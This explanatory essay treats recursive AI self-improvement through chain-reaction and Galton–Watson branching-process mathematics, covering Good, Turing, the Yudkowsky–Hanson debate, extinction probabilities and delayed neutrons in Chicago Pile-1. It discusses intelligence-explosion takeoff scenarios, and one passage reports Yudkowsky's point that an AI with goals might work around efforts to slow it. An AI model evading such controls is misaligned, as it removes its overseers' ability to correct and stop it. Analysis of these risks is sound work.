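# Branching-process criticality and the chain-reaction model of AI improving AI

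## The chain-reaction analogy and its history in thinking about AI

In a chain reaction, each event sets off further events of the same kind. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape from the material, some hit atoms that absorb them without splitting, and some split other uranium atoms, which release neutrons too. Infections spread in a similar way. A person with measles passes the virus to some of the people they meet, and each of those people can pass it on. Ideas can also set off chain reactions. A mathematician proves a theorem, a reader uses the method to solve another problem, and the solution raises a question that someone else answers.

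The same terms apply to all of these cases. A generation is one full turn of the loop, from an event to the events it directly causes. The multiplication factor is the average number of events that one event directly causes. If a patient infects two people and those two infect four more, the first patient's count is two, because the other four caught the disease from someone else.

A process with a multiplication factor below one is subcritical, a process with a factor of exactly one is critical, and anything above one is supercritical. Start with a hundred events. At a factor of 0.9 the next generation has about 90, the one after that 81, and after fifty generations the chain has almost certainly stopped. At a factor of 1.1 the same hundred events have grown to nearly 12,000 after fifty generations. At exactly one, the number drifts up and down by luck with no tendency either way. (Luck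 matters above one as well, since a young chain can die out before it gets going.)

Writers on AI apply the chain-reaction analogy to recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, whether or not humans remain in the loop. Some people reserve the term for software that rewrites itself unaided, but the simplest version of the loop involves people. Researchers at a company use a language model to write code for their experiments and sort through the results. This lets them run more experiments, find a better training method, and use it to train a better model. The new model can do more of the work, so they find the next improvement sooner. One generation runs from a model to the successor it helped build.

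Such a loop can be weak or strong. Suppose a model's help makes its successor 10 points better on some measure of ability, those 10 points add 5 more to the next model, then 2.5, and so on. Every model benefits from the one before it, but the extra gains never total more than 20 points. If the gains were instead 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, their total would grow without limit. The long debate about AI and chain reactions is over which of these series describes AI improving AI, and it began before any machine could help with research.

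### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture in Illinois on machines that build other machines, later published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, so manufacture seems to lose complexity at every step, yet living things have evolved from simple ancestors into elaborate descendants. To explain the difference, he proposed a "critical size", a minimum number of parts below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process "can become explosive". He thought the minimum lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate and said that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly.

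Von Neumann argued that machines need not lose complexity as they build. He described an assembly of a builder that follows a written description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in the right order. When given a description of itself, the assembly produces a second assembly with its own copy of the description attached. This is the break-even case, in which the offspring is as complex as its parent. Von Neumann's critical size is a threshold for how complex a machine's offspring can be. He did not count how many offspring each machine has, so his critical size is related to the multiplication factor but not equivalent to it.

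A year later, the mathematician Alan Turing made the comparison with a nuclear reactor. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test, Turing (1950) was answering an objection he traced to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He wrote that one could picture such a machine as a piano string that sounds when the hammer strikes it and then falls quiet, or as an atomic pile, as reactors were then called, of less than critical size. A neutron that enters the pile from outside causes a disturbance, which dies away. If the pile is made big enough, the disturbance will probably keep growing "until the whole pile is destroyed".

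Turing then applied the analogy to minds. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea from outside leads them to produce, on average, fewer than one new idea. He thought that a rather small share are supercritical, and that in those minds a single idea may grow into a whole theory as each new idea prompts others. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

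Turing did not answer the question of whether a machine could be made supercritical. He wrote that this passage and the paragraph after it "do not claim to be convincing arguments", and called them "recitations tending to produce belief". The rest of his discussion is about teaching a machine as one would teach a child, and he does not return to the atomic pile. Readers who cite the passage as an early forecast of runaway AI are reading something into it, because nothing in it describes a machine improving its own design. The events in Turing's chain are ideas within a single mind, so a machine that was supercritical in his sense could go on having ideas forever without becoming any cleverer.

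I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, moved the chain-reaction analogy from ideas to machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed version of a talk at IBM the previous December, he imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Borrowing a term from atomic piles, he added that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size", and that if so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

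At the end of the lecture, Good concluded from this that research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a useful artificial brain was twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989.

The better-known version is Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build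 such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth's page of quotations from Good).

Good's predicted date was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument has a different gap. His premises imply that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than humans could, but they do not show that each later improvement would be as large as the one before. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' ability, the improvements shrink, for example from 10 to 5 to 2.5, and the explosion dies out. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on the multiplication factor, the ratio of each improvement to the previous one, which he did not estimate.

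### Yudkowsky and the first reactor

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange in a book. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm whose tools improve its own tools, and doubted that any such firm would leave the rest of the economy behind. Yudkowsky replied in part with a story about uranium.

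Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described how Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. They stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and Fermi calculated that the multiplication factor would reach one between layers 56 and 57. When the reaction became self-sustaining, the factor was 1.0006. Yudkowsky compared this with 0.9994, which is only about an eighth of one per cent lower. The uranium and neutrons are the same in both cases, but the neutron count levels off after a small rise at the lower value and keeps climbing until somebody stops it at the higher one. Someone who expected the pile to behave much the same at 57 layers as at 56 would therefore have been badly wrong.

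Yudkowsky argued against the intuition that a process which repeats the same step must have mild effects. He separated two ways in which one development can lead to another. In a cascade, each step leads to something different: farming led to settled trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the output feeds back in as input and the same step happens again. A nuclear reactor is the clearest example. Yudkowsky recognised that AI research doesn't fit neatly into either category, and he called the reactor analogy "inexact" because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be a new invention, and there is no common unit for counting inventions. He still thought that, at a high enough level of abstraction, an observer could ask what an AI's average multiplication factor was.

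A reader objected in the comments under the post that Fermi foresaw the change at layer 57 because he had a precise model of the pile. The reader argued that the story therefore supports trusting whoever has a tested model, and Yudkowsky had not produced one. Another commenter, who was more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, conceded that he lacked such a model and said the story showed only that such a takeoff was plausible. That seems the right verdict on the 2008 version. It shows that smooth causes can have abrupt results, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is such a case.

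In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) partly accepted this. He retold the reactor story more briefly but with more of the physics, and wrote in a footnote, "No argument by analogy is intended". He used the reactor as a simple process to examine before a more complicated one, an AI using its thinking to improve that thinking. He called the further improvement it gets back "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had named the step missing from Good's argument the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in the intelligence of some systems brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

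Yudkowsky then described three worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below one because most problems require exponentially more computing for each further step of performance, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 6 units brings the work to 1,000,006 units and the improvement to 6.000003, so the loop continues but adds practically nothing.

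In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, the multiplication factor is slightly above one. The evidence for this scenario is economic history, in which many clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AI gradually joins that economy and speeds it up, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

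An "intelligence explosion" requires a multiplication factor well above one and fast cycles of improvement. The evidence offered for it comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability apparently did not require exponentially more selection. Humans also developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

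The three scenarios rest on different bodies of evidence, none of which is about AI systems doing AI research. Yudkowsky warned that every scenario involved many extra assumptions, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to expect an answer as exact as Fermi's. He also pointed out that the analogy fails on control, because a nuclear pile does not resist when an engineer inserts a neutron-absorbing rod, while an AI with goals might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down.

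Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still use the analogy in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they call the jump at a factor of one a "threshold effect". They think AI will probably go through something similar, and they cite human brains, which are three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan. That comparison supports a threshold in ability, but it is weaker support for a threshold in a feedback loop, because apes did not design human brains. They add that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie, and that their case for the danger of superintelligence does not depend on one.

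Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explains "criticality" in AI as the moment when a model no longer needs humans to train a stronger successor, which then builds a stronger one still. This definition conflates automation with accelerating progress. A laboratory could remove every human from the process and still see smaller gains with each model, or keep its whole staff and see larger ones. The test analogous to reactor criticality is whether progress speeds up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

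### The claim and its assumptions

In the chain-reaction analogy, a smooth change in an input can abruptly change the eventual outcome. The multiplication factor rises smoothly as a nuclear pile gains layers, an infectious patient meets more people in a day, or a model can do a larger share of research. A disturbance dies away when the factor is below one, but can grow until it meets some limit when the factor is above one. The analogy leaves open how fast this happens. At a factor of 1.0006, a quantity needs more than a thousand generations to double, which takes less than twenty minutes if each generation lasts under a second and more than 11,000 years if each lasts ten years.

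Carrying the claim over from neutrons to AI research takes four assumptions, and each of them could fail.

- AI research must contain units that one can count, as one counts neutrons or patients, or else an average number of new events per event has no meaning.
- The multiplication factor must stay fairly stable from one generation to the next, even though every better model changes the system that is doing the improving.
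- One turn of the loop must be short, since a factor above one brings rapid growth only if the generations follow each other quickly.
- The reaction must have plenty of fuel, which for AI means ideas still within reach as well as chips and electricity.

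## Galton–Watson branching processes and the threshold at one

In the simplest mathematical model of a chain reaction, the units are easy to count, the multiplication factor is constant, the fuel never runs out, and time is measured only in generations. The model comes from nineteenth-century attempts to explain why so many prominent families had died out.

Between 1583 and 1654 the Swiss town of Berne admitted 487 families to its bourgeoisie, and by 1783 only 108 of them remained. *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics* (Bacaër, 2011) takes this count from Thomas Malthus and describes how writers in the 1840s came to think that upper-class families were especially likely to die out. Jules Bienaymé, an inspector general at the French finance ministry, answered in *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles* (1845) that a great many families would die out by chance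 even in a growing population.

Bienaymé considered the average number of sons who grow up to replace each man. If the average is below one, families die out. If it is exactly one, they still die out, but more slowly. If it is above one, the probability of extinction rises over the generations towards a limit short of certainty, which can be found by solving an equation. This is a complete and correct statement of the threshold theorem, but Bienaymé published it without a proof, and hardly anyone noticed it until the 1970s.

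The English polymath Francis Galton took up the problem in 1873, unaware of Bienaymé's note. Some people had concluded from the loss of famous surnames that comfort and intellect reduce fertility. Galton objected that nobody could judge this without knowing how many surnames chance alone would remove. He tried to calculate the number for 10,000 people, found the work "intolerably tedious", and eventually passed the problem to Henry William Watson, a mathematician and clergyman.

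The first example in Watson and Galton (1874), *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families*, gives each man an equal chance of having no sons, one son or two. The average is one, so the expected male population stays constant, but a third of the surnames vanish in the first generation and about two thirds within five. In the second example, each man has five chances of a son, each with a probability of one quarter. The average is 1.25, so the expected male population grows by a quarter per generation. The share of extinct surnames is 23.7% after one generation, 47.7% after five and 53.3% after ten, and the tenth generation adds only 0.6 points.

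Watson then concluded that every surname tends to extinction, even in the growing population. He had an equation that the long-run share of lost surnames must satisfy, and he saw that a share of one satisfies it. He also thought the result obvious, because "a surname once lost can never be recovered" and each generation brings a further chance of loss. But his equation has another solution at about 0.553, which his own figures were approaching. This is the correct share, so about 45% of the surnames in his second example last forever. His verbal argument fails because the chance of loss shrinks so fast over the generations that extinction never becomes certain. A surname that has lasted ten generations usually belongs to many men, and it is lost only if all their lines fail.

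Watson's mistake went uncorrected for half a century. Around 1900 Pontus Fahlbeck, who studied the Swedish nobility, noticed that Watson's law contradicted his own finding that nothing forces families to die out. He accepted both and decided that mathematical necessity "has no power over reality" (translated by Jagers, 2009, in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*). The biologist J. B. S. Haldane got the right answer in 1927 while studying mutant genes, and in 1930 the Danish actuary Johan Steffensen published the proof that textbooks still use. According to the entry *Bienaymé, Irenée Jules* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, more than eighty years passed between Bienaymé's statement and the next correct one.

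### The process and its averages

Mathematicians now call the model a Galton–Watson process, a name that Athreya and Ney (2011), in *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes*, credit to the American mathematician Theodore Harris. Harris (1948), in *Branching Processes*, defined it in terms of family trees. An individual has no offspring with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂, and so on. The offspring form the next generation, and the parents are no longer counted. Every individual in every generation has the same probabilities and reproduces independently of the others. The multiplication factor is the average number of offspring per individual, m = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + ….

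Real populations violate both conditions. Watson and Galton acknowledged that the probabilities would drift as a nation progressed or declined, but thought the drift too slow to matter. Bienaymé took the drift more seriously. He counted about 200 generations in recorded history, doubted that the earth had become much more populated in that time, and inferred that the human multiplication factor must sometimes have been above one and sometimes below. Jagers considers independence a proper idealisation that "obviously takes us far from reality".

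The averages are easy to derive. If a generation has Z members and each has m offspring on average, the expected size of the next generation is mZ. One founder therefore has m expected children, m² expected grandchildren and mⁿ expected descendants in generation n. When m is below one, the expected total over all generations, counting the founder, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

This comes to 10 at m = 0.9, 100 at m = 0.99 and 1,000 at m = 0.999. The same sum gives the 20-point limit in the earlier example of AI models.

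Expected population size depends on the starting size and the mean number of offspring per individual, m. It doesn't depend on whether individuals reproduce independently or how the offspring are divided among the parents. Suppose two populations start at the same size and have the same m, but in one every individual has about the same number of offspring, while in the other most have none. Their expected sizes will be equal in every generation, but their chances of dying out can be very different.

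### Extinction as a fixed point

To find the probability that a line dies out, combine the offspring probabilities into a single function:

f(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³ + …

This is the generating function of the offspring distribution. Suppose x is the probability that any one child's line fails. If a founder has two children, the founder's line fails only if both children's lines fail, which has probability x². With three children the probability is x³, and with none it is 1. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by how often each number of children occurs, gives f(x), the probability that the founder's line fails.

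Let xₙ be the probability that the line is extinct by generation n. Then x₀ = 0, because the founder exists, and the same reasoning gives xₙ = f(xₙ₋₁) for each later generation.

Take a founder who has no children with probability 1/4, one child with probability 1/4 and two with probability 1/2, so that m = 1.25. The chance of extinction is 0.25 after one generation, 0.344 after two, 0.395 after three and 0.427 after four. These values rise towards a number that f leaves unchanged, a fixed point, where x = f(x). Here the equation has two solutions, 0.5 and 1. (Bienaymé's friend Antoine-Augustin Cournot showed in 1847 that when nobody has more than two children, the solutions are always 1 and p₀/p₂.)

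Watson reached this point with his own example but chose the wrong solution. Steffensen's short proof shows that the smallest solution is the right one. The function f increases with x because none of its coefficients is negative. If x* is any fixed point, the sequence starts at 0 ≤ x*, and whenever xₙ₋₁ ≤ x*, it follows that xₙ = f(xₙ₋₁) ≤ f(x*) = x*. The sequence therefore never exceeds any fixed point, so it must converge to the smallest one, which is 0.5 in the example.

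The multiplication factor m determines whether f has a fixed point below one. On a graph of f from x = 0 to x = 1, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal line on which height equals x. The curve starts at height p₀ and ends at height 1, because the probabilities add up to one. It is straight or bends upwards throughout, and its slope at x = 1 is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is m. If m is one or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until they meet at x = 1, so 1 is the only fixed point and extinction is certain, except in a population where everyone has exactly one child. If m is greater than one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at x = 1, so it lies below the diagonal just before that point. If some individuals have no children, the curve also starts above the diagonal, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere in between, and the value of x at the crossing is the extinction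 probability.

### Numbers for Poisson offspring

Getting actual numbers requires a particular offspring distribution. In 1922 the statistician R. A. Fisher imagined a plant that produces 80 seeds, each with a 1 in 80 chance of growing into a new plant. When there are many small independent chances like this, the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the mean. Its generating function is f(x) = e^(m(x−1)), and its variance equals m. If s = 1 − x is the probability that a line survives forever, the fixed-point equation becomes

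s = 1 − e^(−ms).

Zero always solves this equation. When m is above one there is also a positive solution, and that is the survival probability.

| m | Expected size of generation 10 | Chance of being alive in generation 10 | Chance of surviving forever | Expected total size of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 8% | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 15% | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0 | infinite |
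| 1.01 | 1.10 | 17% | 2% | infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 25% | 18% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 58 | 58% | 58% | infinite |
| 2 | 1,024 | 80% | 80% | infinite |

A subcritical process can still produce a lot before it stops. In one of Turing's subcritical minds, with m = 0.9, each outside idea eventually leads to nine more on average. A steady supply from outside can keep such a process going indefinitely. The lecture notes *Branching Processes I* include a version in which newcomers join every generation. With one newcomer per generation and m = 0.9, the average size settles at ten, because nine tenths of ten plus one is ten. Steady output therefore isn't evidence that the multiplication factor is one or more. In AI research, where people keep supplying new ideas, progress could continue year after year with the loop well below critical.

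### Why critical lines die out

At m = 1 the expected size of every generation is one, yet every line eventually dies out. Both can be true because the expected size is the probability that a line is still alive multiplied by the average size of the surviving lines. As that probability falls, the average size of the surviving lines rises, which keeps the product at one.

In Bienaymé's own example, half of all men have no sons and half have two. Of a hundred families, each starting with one man, about five are left after 35 generations, or eleven to twelve centuries. The expected number of men is still a hundred, so each remaining family has about twenty. For large n, the chance that a line lasts n generations is close to 2/(σ²n), where σ² is the variance of the number of offspring, and the surviving lines have an average of about σ²n/2 members, the reciprocal of that chance. (The survey by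 Athreya and Ney prints the limit for the survival probability upside down.)

A critical family's size changes at random, with no tendency to return to an earlier level, and a family that reaches zero stays there. The same is true of whole populations. In Watson and Galton's first example, only the average size of the male population stays constant, though they wrote that the population itself "remains constant". A critical population of a hundred founders, with Poisson-distributed numbers of offspring, has about an 18% chance of lasting a thousand generations, and it will eventually die out.

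The expected total at m = 1 is infinite for a similar reason. Every critical line ends, so each has a finite total, but rare lines grow so large before they end that the average is infinite.

### Early death above one

Even at m = 1.1, about 82% of Poisson lines die out, most of them quickly. A third of all lines end with the founder, and four fifths of the lines that eventually die out do so within five generations. The lines that die out behave just like subcritical ones. Their members average 0.91 offspring each, and the average line has about eleven members in total.

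Survival can be even rarer in real populations, where the number of offspring varies more than in the Poisson model. According to Bacaër, the demographer Alfred Lotka fitted the theory to the 1920 census of white Americans and found an average of 1.26 sons per man but an extinction probability of 0.82. A Poisson distribution with the same average would give about 0.62. Jagers mentions realistic historical patterns in which the average is 2 and three lines in four still disappear.

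Lines that escape early death grow by a factor of about m per generation. Athreya and Ney state Harris's theorem that the size of generation n, divided by mⁿ, converges to a fixed value that varies by chance from line to line. A head start from early luck, such as having four children in the first generation instead of one, is therefore permanent. The expected size mⁿ is an average over all lines, including those that have died, so the surviving lines are larger on average. At m = 1.1 they eventually average 5.7 times mⁿ. Someone who studied only surviving lines would therefore overestimate how fast a new line is likely to grow.

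### What changes sharply at one

The survival probability does not jump at the threshold, although Bienaymé noticed "a sort of discontinuity" there. The extinction probability is one solution of the fixed-point equation when m is at or below one and a different solution when m is above one, but the two solutions coincide at m = 1.

A short calculation shows how fast survival rises past the threshold. When m is slightly above one, s is small, and f(1 − s) is approximately 1 − ms + σ²s²/2. Setting this equal to 1 − s and dividing by s gives

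s ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ².

In 1927 Haldane found the version for Poisson-distributed offspring, where σ² is close to one and the survival probability s is roughly 2(m − 1). A gene whose carriers have 1% more offspring than average has about a 2% chance of spreading instead of vanishing. Because the general approximation divides by the variance, survival is less likely when offspring numbers are more unequal. The survival probability is zero for m up to one and then rises continuously, with a corner at m = 1.

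The expected total size of a line grows gradually toward infinity as m rises to the threshold at one, doubling each time the gap between m and one halves. Someone who could measure the average size of many cascades would therefore see it growing well before the process became critical.

Over any fixed number of generations, a line's chance of survival changes smoothly as m passes through one. After ten generations, 15% of Poisson lines are alive at m = 0.99, 16% at m = 1 and 17% at m = 1.01, so nobody could distinguish these cases by watching a single line. Even larger differences in m take time to show. After fifty generations, about 0.1% of lines are alive at m = 0.9, 4% at m = 1 and 18% at m = 1.1. For a single line, the strict division between processes that must die out and those that may live forever exists only in the limit of infinitely many generations.

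### Starting with many lines

The threshold becomes much sharper when a process starts with many founders. If one founder's line dies out with probability q, then k independent lines all die out with probability qᵏ. At m = 1.1, where q is 0.82, the chance of complete extinction is 82% with one founder, 14% with ten, and about four in a billion with a hundred. At m = 0.9, extinction is certain for any number of founders.

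As m falls toward one, a process needs more founders to have the same chance of survival. With Poisson offspring, a 99% chance requires about 24 founders at m = 1.1, about 230 at m = 1.01 and about 3,800 at m = 1.0006, the factor in Fermi's first reactor. As the number of founders increases, the graph of survival probability against m approaches a step from zero to one at m = 1. This is why a tiny change in m could matter so much in the Chicago pile, even though a single chain at m = 1.0006 would die out more than 99% of the time.

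Having many founders also makes the eventual population size more predictable. *Branching Processes I* gives the long-run variance of the ratio of a line's size to mⁿ as σ²/(m² − m), which is 1/(m − 1) for Poisson offspring. At m = 1.1, a population with a hundred founders typically ends up about 32% above or below its expected size. With ten thousand founders, the typical deviation falls to about 3%, and a simple growth formula with no randomness describes the population well.

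These figures all assume that the lines succeed or fail independently. A famine that halves every family's prospects in the same year affects all the lines at once, so a hundred lines give much less protection against extinction than qᵏ implies. If research ideas multiplied in this way with m = 1.1, a lone idea's line would die out about five times in six, while a field pursuing several hundred unrelated ideas would almost certainly keep growing. But ideas that rely on the same method or compete for the same computing budget can fail together, so several hundred ideas may form far fewer independent lines.

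## Delayed neutrons and the speed of a chain reaction

The Galton–Watson model measures time only in generations, regardless of how long they last. In a nuclear reactor, the length of a generation matters as much as the multiplication factor. That length depends mostly on delayed neutrons, which make up less than 1% of the neutrons.

### The life of a neutron

A slow neutron that hits an atom of uranium-235 often splits it. Fast neutrons split it much less often, so most reactors surround the fuel with a moderator, a material such as water or graphite whose atoms slow neutrons through repeated collisions. In *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, the US Department of Energy (DOE) follows 1,000 newly released neutrons through one generation.

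A few of the 1,000 neutrons split uranium atoms while still fast, which brings the number to 1,040. Of these, 140 leak out of the reactor before they have slowed down, and uranium-238, the more common kind, captures another 180 as they slow down. That leaves 720 slow neutrons. Another 100 leak out, and the moderator, the structure and other materials that cannot split absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495. Some of those cause no fission, but each fission releases 2.42 neutrons on average, so the fuel returns about 2.02 neutrons for every one it absorbs. The next generation therefore starts with 1,000 neutrons again.

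The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation, divided by the number that absorption and leakage removed in the generation before. Engineers calculate it by multiplying six ratios, one for each stage of the neutron's life:

k = 1.04 × 0.865 × 0.80 × 0.861 × 0.799 × 2.02 = 1.00

Because k is a product, a small change at any stage shifts it. If the non-fuel materials absorbed 122 neutrons instead of 125, the fuel would absorb 498 and release about 1,006, raising k to 1.006. That difference of three neutrons in a thousand would bring a steadily running reactor close to the point where nobody could control it.

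### Critical size

Leakage removes 240 neutrons in DOE's example. If the same materials extended infinitely in every direction, no neutrons could leak and k would be about 1.34. Physicists call this value k∞. It depends only on the materials and their arrangement, and a real reactor's k is always lower.

A larger reactor falls short by less. Fission releases neutrons throughout the volume, but only those near the surface are likely to escape. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by four, so a smaller share of the neutrons start out near the edge. Neutrons are also sparser there than at the centre. The two effects together make the leaking share fall roughly with the square of the radius. For a large sphere of radius R,

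k ≈ k∞ − π²L²/R²,

where L measures how far a neutron typically drifts before something absorbs it. The critical size is the radius at which k equals one. If k∞ is one or less, no such radius exists, and piling up more material will never start a self-sustaining reaction.

Fermi's pile, Chicago Pile-1, had only a small margin for losing neutrons, so the purity of its materials mattered a great deal. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the published version of a wartime report, describes a flattened ball of about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide. L was about 26 cm. From the pile's effective radius of 3.55 metres, Fermi inferred an average k∞ of about 1.054, so roughly one neutron in twenty was leaking out. In tests of one uranium oxide lattice, a better brand of graphite raised k∞ from 1.032 to 1.039, which by the formula above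 shrinks the critical volume by about a third.

The team could tell from neutron counts that the pile was approaching criticality. Uranium atoms occasionally split spontaneously, and in a subcritical pile each neutron released this way starts a chain that ends after 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, the same sum as for subcritical family lines. As k approaches one, the neutron level in the pile rises without limit. A detector foil at the centre registered 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 470 at 36, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, a ratio that should reach zero at the critical size, and extrapolated that it would do so at about the 56th layer. The builders stopped at the 57th. The difference between layers 56 and 57 that Yudkowsky emphasised was real, but the team had been able to anticipate it for weeks from the counts, which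 nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

How fast the neutron population grows depends on the generation time as well as on k. When k is close to one, the growth rate per second is

γ ≈ (k − 1)/T,

where T is the generation time in seconds, and the doubling time is 0.69/γ. At k = 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 generations.

In a reactor moderated with ordinary water, a neutron takes about 0.0001 seconds to slow down and cause another fission, according to MIT's *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects*. Heavy water and graphite absorb fewer neutrons, so neutrons travel through them for longer. Teaching notes on Canadian heavy-water reactors from nuceng.ca (2004) give a time of 0.001 seconds, and the time in graphite is about the same. If each fission took 0.001 seconds to cause the next, Fermi's pile should have doubled its output every 1.2 seconds.

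It grew far more slowly because some neutrons arrive late. More than 99% are prompt, meaning they leave the atom at the moment it splits. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from certain radioactive fragments of the split atom. After seconds or minutes, these fragments decay into atoms with enough surplus energy to emit a neutron. Richard Roberts and colleagues found the first evidence of delayed neutrons in 1939, within months of the discovery of fission.

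The most careful early measurements came from Los Alamos. In *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium*, Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler (1957) irradiated samples of a few grams, sent them through a pneumatic tube to a shielded counter and recorded how the neutron emission declined. Six groups of delayed neutrons, with half-lives from 0.18 to 54.5 seconds, fitted the data for uranium-235. Five groups did not fit the data, and adding a seventh did not improve the fit. The average delay, weighting each group by its share of the delayed neutrons, is about 12.7 seconds.

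Delayed neutrons make up about 0.65% of the neutrons in a uranium-235 reactor. In MIT's calculation for a water-moderated reactor, the generation time is 0.0001 seconds for the 99.35% that are prompt neutrons and 12.2 seconds for the delayed ones. The mean is 0.079 seconds, nearly 800 times longer than with prompt neutrons alone.

In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006. Counting only prompt neutrons, each neutron led to about 0.994 others, so the prompt neutrons alone formed a subcritical process, and any chain of them died out, usually within a second. Each delayed neutron started such a chain, which contained about 169 neutrons on average. The radioactive fragments from the chain's fissions then released about 1.10 new delayed neutrons, on average some twelve seconds later, and each of those started another short chain.

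We can therefore describe the pile as having a factor of 1.0006 and a generation of about 0.08 seconds, or a factor of 1.10 and a generation of about 12.5 seconds. Both descriptions are correct and give nearly the same growth rate. The first counts every neutron as an event, while the second counts only the delayed ones.

The second description leads directly to the standard formula. Write β for the delayed fraction and τ for the average delay. One delayed neutron leads to β/(β − (k − 1)) others, and subtracting one and dividing by the delay gives

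γ ≈ (k − 1) / [τ(β − (k − 1))].

Engineers call this the one-group approximation because it replaces the six groups with a single average group. It holds only while k − 1 is well below β.

### How fast Chicago Pile-1 grew

For k = 1.0006, β = 0.0065 and τ = 12.5 seconds, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.0081 per second and a doubling time of 85 seconds. Using all six groups from Keepin and colleagues shortens the doubling time to about 75 seconds, because fragments that decay quickly matter more when the population is growing. Either way, the delayed neutrons slowed the pile's growth by a factor of sixty or more.

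Fermi's figures are close to this but differ slightly from each other. He reports that with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips out, the intensity rose by about "a factor of 2 every minute", but he also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. That term normally means the time in which a quantity changes by a factor of e, or 2.72. A relaxation time of two minutes then means a doubling time of 83 seconds, almost exactly what the one-group formula predicts. "Every minute" looks like a rougher description of the same rise.

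Yudkowsky writes that the pile's intensity doubled every two minutes. This figure most likely comes from confusing relaxation time with doubling time, a mistake that dates back to at least 1945. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from that year, explains relaxation time as "the time for the intensity to double". The length of the run can't be used to check the figure, because accounts of the run also differ. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes after it went critical, but according to Argonne National Laboratory's history of the experiment, the reaction became self-sustaining only at the end of those 28 minutes.

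Yudkowsky makes a larger error when he writes that with k = 1.0006 on prompt neutrons, the neutron level in the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is right for a neutron generation of 0.0001 seconds, as in ordinary water, but about ten times too fast for graphite, where the doubling time would have been 1.2 seconds. Fermi's safety rods took about two seconds to drop into the pile. In that time the neutron level would have roughly tripled at the graphite rate, but grown more than 100,000-fold at Yudkowsky's. His broader point still holds, since if somebody had kept adding uranium without understanding delayed neutrons, the reaction would soon have grown too fast for falling rods to stop.

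The pile was so easy to control by hand that the team hardly used the automatic regulator it had built. Any single cadmium strip could make the pile subcritical. With one of the strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, so an operator could hold the power steady by moving the strip a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

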